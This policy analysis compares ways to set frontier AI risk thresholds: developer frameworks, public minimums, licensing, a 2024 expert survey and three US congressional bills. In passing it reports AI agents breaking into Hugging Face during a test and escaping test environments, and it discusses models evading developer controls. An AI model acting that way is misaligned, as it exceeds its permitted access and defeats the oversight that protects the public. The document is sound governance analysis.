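CSIS sees signs of consensus on laws that make developers adopt and publish safety frameworks, as the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 do. A federal discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have extended this approach nationwide. It would have required large developers to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks and undergo outside audits, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, one of the draft's two main backers.

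This arrangement keeps most of the developers' advantage in knowledge and speed and gives their promises legal force. Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, welcomed a later version of the bill. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, he argued that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work", because AI is hard to measure and moves faster than any law.

Freedman's argument is convincing for tests, which new models can make obsolete within months, but less so for the amount of risk the tests are meant to detect. The number of deaths people would tolerate doesn't change when a company releases a better model, so a legislature could set that limit in law and still let the tests change. When the law leaves both to developers, two companies can obey it while accepting very different risks.

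### A public body sets a minimum

In their GovAI paper on risk thresholds, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung consider regulators the most legitimate actors to define acceptable risk. Many of the people an AI-assisted epidemic would kill have never used the model or agreed to its terms. They can vote against a government that accepts too much risk, but they have no such power over a company.

A minimum also makes companies more consistent and protects the careful ones. If every developer has to meet the same security standard before training a model, none can gain an advantage by skipping the work. This would partly solve the collective action problem that Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping its promise to pause.

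Public bodies know less than developers and usually act more slowly, as the EU has with its compute threshold. Companies may also treat a legal minimum as all they can be expected to do. When OpenAI wrote its framework for legal compliance, it defined severe harm with figures close to California's.

Governments have conflicts of interest too. They want tax revenue, military advantage and national champions, and may set a low minimum to get them. All three main bills before the US Congress would put the new AI regulator in the Commerce Department, whose job includes promoting American business. A government limit is still better than letting a company set its own, because a regulator doesn't lose a sale when it says no, and courts and voters can hold it to account.

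### A public body approves each model

Under most safety laws, an official who wants to stop a product must show that it is dangerous or breaks a rule. A licensing law shifts this burden to the developer, who must show that the model is safe enough and can't release it until the regulator agrees.

Whether an authority has licensing powers or only emergency powers matters a great deal when the evidence is unclear, as it often is for AI. METR's reviewers, for example, agreed that the risk from misaligned Anthropic models was low but found the company's evidence inadequate. A licensing authority that shared this view could have withheld approval until Anthropic produced better evidence. An authority with only emergency powers would have had no grounds to act, because nobody had found an immediate danger.

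Requiring approval would delay the release of models, including those that do more good than harm. A six-month approval process would have kept even the restricted version of Astra from the people who repair software. Approval would also give officials a lot of power over individual companies. A government could hold back a model because it disliked the company's politics, and cite safety as the reason.

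The authority also needs enough skilled staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposals for federal regulation, warns that a requirement to assess models before release works only as well as the agency that carries it out. In the US, that agency would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, which would have to keep up with every frontier release. If it couldn't, it would have to approve models it had barely examined or delay others for no good reason.

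Approval at release also comes too late for some dangers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so requiring a licence to sell the model would not have prevented the break-in. An approval law would have to cover use inside the company as well, so the same officials would have more applications to review.

### What experts preferred in 2024

The best evidence of expert opinion is the survey by Schuett and colleagues. They invited 379 people, 268 from the OECD's network of AI experts and the rest other AI researchers. Between mid-September and mid-October 2024, 166 took part, in similar numbers from universities, governments, companies and civil society. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They could skip any statement, and fewer than 130 answered the question about who should set thresholds.

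| Who should set thresholds | Average score |
|---|---|
| Panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

Participants rejected company control much more firmly than government control. They also rejected giving companies sole control until governments are ready, which is roughly how thresholds for dangerous capabilities began.

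The second row is the most awkward for supporters of a public minimum. Participants were neutral on average about governments and companies working together, which the survey illustrated with governments setting the outer bounds and companies setting individual thresholds within them. They may have wanted more groups involved, given how much they preferred panels. But a panel can't impose fines, and participants strongly agreed that government authorities should be able to enforce thresholds (1.46). Both preferences could be met if a broad panel advises and a public body decides.

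Participants gave the statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set a score of 1.54, the second-highest in the survey and higher than any preference about institutions. They preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to state bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79) for checking whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Private-sector participants were neutral about basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (−0.08), while others mildly favoured it (0.70). They were also less supportive of requiring companies to notify an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.5 against 1.33). These gaps are consistent with companies resisting outside limits, but the private-sector group was small, and comparing answers to 98 statements will produce some differences by chance.

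Schuett and colleagues point out that they never asked whether thresholds were a suitable tool, and that their questions may have implied that thresholds were suitable. The survey is also two years old, so participants answered before the EU's Code of Practice and SB 53 existed, and before AI agents escaped from test environments in 2026. Their answers show what informed people wanted, but don't show whether any arrangement works.

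Ordinary people had little say, as only 45 took part in a separate online consultation. The experts wanted advice from academics (1.43) and civil society (1.28) much more than from the public (0.66), and some worried that the public lacks the technical knowledge to contribute. A lack of technical knowledge is a poor reason to exclude voters from a decision about how many deaths to risk, though it is a good reason not to ask them to design a virology test.

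### Whether nuclear power is a precedent

At the AI Action Summit in France, the OECD and the UK's AI Security Institute brought together AI developers, the EU's AI Office, and people from the nuclear and aviation industries. The OECD's article about the talks has the same title as the paper by Koessler and colleagues, *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*.

Aviation and nuclear power both use numerical limits. The US aviation regulator, for example, requires that failures that would prevent a safe landing happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Some participants doubted that anyone could set such a limit for AI, because frontier systems are new, keep changing and have little history of accidents. They also serve so many purposes that it is hard to list the ways they might cause harm. Others replied that nuclear power was new too when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

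The reply answers the objection about novelty but not the one about purpose. Engineers who had never seen a reactor melt down could still work out how pumps and valves might fail, because a reactor has one job and a fixed design. Nobody can do the same for a chatbot that writes software, advises chemists and runs other programs. The nuclear precedent therefore supports setting a limit on harm before there are many accidents to learn from, but it gives less reason to expect that anyone can calculate whether an AI model meets that limit.

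Participants also said that setting thresholds involves many value judgements, because it means deciding how safe is safe enough. They warned that expressing a threshold as a probability can hide these judgements. For example, a limit of one death in a million looks like a measurement, even though someone chose that number. They wanted governments, developers, civil society and the public to be involved in the choice, which is close to what the survey found.

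### Three bills in the US Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious frontier AI bills that members of Congress had proposed by early December 2026. Each would let the government block a dangerous model, and none would override stronger state laws. The bills differ mainly in how much they would leave to developers. The comparison also includes a draft that Anthropic has shown to lawmakers.

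| Proposal | Who would define danger | Who would test models | Who could block a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Congress defines catastrophic risk; developers write thresholds | Private verifiers with a government licence | Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order |
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Independent verifiers | The government, by withholding approval |
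| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The government, through binding safety standards | Government evaluators inside companies | Secretary of Commerce |
| Anthropic's draft | The bill itself, through fixed amounts and causes of harm | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | The government, if the risk is imminent |

The FRONTIER Act is closest to the second arrangement, in which developers write thresholds that the law requires. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the version introduced in July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan shows that this version defined catastrophic risk with nearly the same figures as California's law, but covered more causes. The bill's definition included help with building a cyber weapon, so it could cover an attack that a criminal directs closely. California's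 definition probably leaves out such attacks.

Large developers would write their own thresholds, and a new Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for the frameworks that contain them. The very largest developers would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether they had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The July version defined that risk as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed it.

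That definition could permit a lot of danger. If a model is expected to bring $100 billion in benefits, on a simple reading a 5% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe would be acceptable, because the expected loss is $50 billion. It also does not account for who gains and who loses. Customers and shareholders would receive most of the benefits, but a catastrophe could harm anyone.

The July version set careful limits on the power to block models. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days, and a final one 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. If the developer objected, the Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing. These limits make it hard for a government to use safety as a pretext, but officials who merely can't rule out a danger would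 also struggle to keep a model off the market.

Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three bills, with no binding federal safety standards. The July version would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. The revision dropped that restriction. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the July version, has not formally backed the revised version.

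Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, as Targeted News Service reported. It would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would effectively formalize the Trump administration's current approach, so the US may already be closer to the fourth arrangement in practice than in law. Writing the approach into law would at least let developers and the public see the rules, and make it harder for a later president to drop them.

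The SAFE AI Act would take the most power away from developers. The government would set safety standards that models must meet, and its evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. In her office's press release announcing the outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs argues that "no industry gets to police itself" and calls the proposal a floor that states may build on.

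The draft also covers automated AI research. According to Hashim and colleagues, CAISI could require companies to set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. For example, the agency could turn Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress into a limit for every company. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against others, so a developer might have to pay for a break-in like the one at Hugging Face even if its model had crossed no threshold.

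Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the emergency powers would start almost immediately. Less than 16 months passed between the release of Claude Opus 4, when Anthropic first applied its higher safeguards, and the release of GPT-6 Astra. By the time the standards took effect, they would apply to models that nobody had seen when Congress debated the Act.

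Anthropic's draft AI safety bill shows what thresholds one developer would accept. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above the figures in California's SB 53. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. Anthropic confirmed the draft and called its policies sensible.

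Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, replies that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. A new power to block models can make this harder if it replaces broader powers. The July version of the FRONTIER Act had a similar feature, because its emergency orders would have been the only way for federal officials to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk.

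The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

### If one country acts alone

A strict threshold in one country may do little good if dangerous models are available from another. Employees of AI companies seem to share this concern. In July 2026, more than 1,300 of them, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, it asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

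How much a national threshold helps depends on the danger. If a model might escape from its developer's computers and attack a hospital, the threshold reduces the risk from every developer in that country, whatever developers elsewhere do. If a criminal might use a model to help with a cyberattack, the threshold works only until an equally capable model is available elsewhere, perhaps as a free download like Moonshot's Kimi K3.

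But Kimi K3 was still well behind the leading models, so a threshold that covered only American companies would have delayed criminals' access to the strongest hacking abilities. Defenders could have used that time to fix their software. Such a delay helps less against biological weapons, because defences against them take longer to build.

If a country acts alone and its rules slow its own developers, foreign developers may also catch up, and the country will have less influence over how the technology develops. This is a reason to set a national minimum for the most severe dangers and to push for the same minimum abroad. It is a weaker reason for leaving thresholds to companies, because a company that acts alone has the same problem and less power to solve it.

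### Splitting the task

No single body has the legitimacy, knowledge and independence to set the thresholds, so it makes sense to divide the work. A public body would decide how much risk is acceptable. Technical bodies would turn that decision into tests, developers would supply the evidence, and someone else would check that evidence.

An early version of the FRONTIER Act had some of these features. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article that supports the bill, describes a system in which CAISI would set the acceptable level of risk with help from the White House science office, national security agencies and outside experts. Independent verifiers would monitor developers' models and report at least twice a year. But CAISI is a technical agency, so elected politicians would still have avoided the hardest choice, which is how much risk to accept.

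Verifiers need protection from pressure by the developers they assess. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department set verifiers' qualifications, including independence from their clients, but let each developer choose its own verifier. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Under either rule, verifiers would still have a reason to please developers, because a strict one can lose next year's contract. A regulator could fix this by assigning verifiers to developers and paying the verifiers from a levy on the industry. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, the government could simply run the assessments itself, which might be faster and more independent.

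A deeper objection is that the split depends on a calculation nobody can yet do well. Suppose a legislature decides that no model may raise the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people by more than 10 in a million. A technical body estimates that 20 groups a year attempt such an attack, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success. The yearly chance without the model is then about 20 in a million, so the limit with the model is about 30 in a million. If the number of attempts stays the same, the rule allows the model to make each group up to 50% more likely to succeed.

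Now suppose that 200 groups try each year. The chance without the model is about 200 in a million, and the limit allows it to rise only to 210. To stay within the limit, the model can make each group at most 5% more likely to succeed, a difference too small for an ordinary laboratory study to detect. The legislature's limit is the same in both cases, but the test is ten times as strict in one as in the other because it depends on how many groups try, which no one knows.

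Whoever estimates that number largely sets the threshold. If the estimate comes from unelected experts, or from the developer's own threat model, the legislature's decision gives the result undeserved legitimacy. Participants in the OECD's talks identified part of this problem when they discussed how hard it is to translate between risk thresholds and capability thresholds. The experts in the survey were neutral about using a risk threshold as a strict rule for release, mainly because current estimates are unreliable.

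The objection rules out the version of the split in which politicians name a probability and leave the rest to specialists. It doesn't justify giving the task back to developers, who face the same uncertainty and also have a product to sell. It would be better to make the technical body publish its estimates and show how the threshold would change if they were wrong. Where plausible estimates lead to very different tests, as they do here, the public body should choose between the tests itself.

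The public body should also decide what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. It could require extra safeguards whenever a developer can't rule out a dangerous capability, which is the standard OpenAI voluntarily applied to Astra, or only after someone has shown that the capability exists. Politicians can make that choice without knowing how many groups want to build a biological weapon. For the next few models, the choice is likely to matter more than any probability they could write into law.
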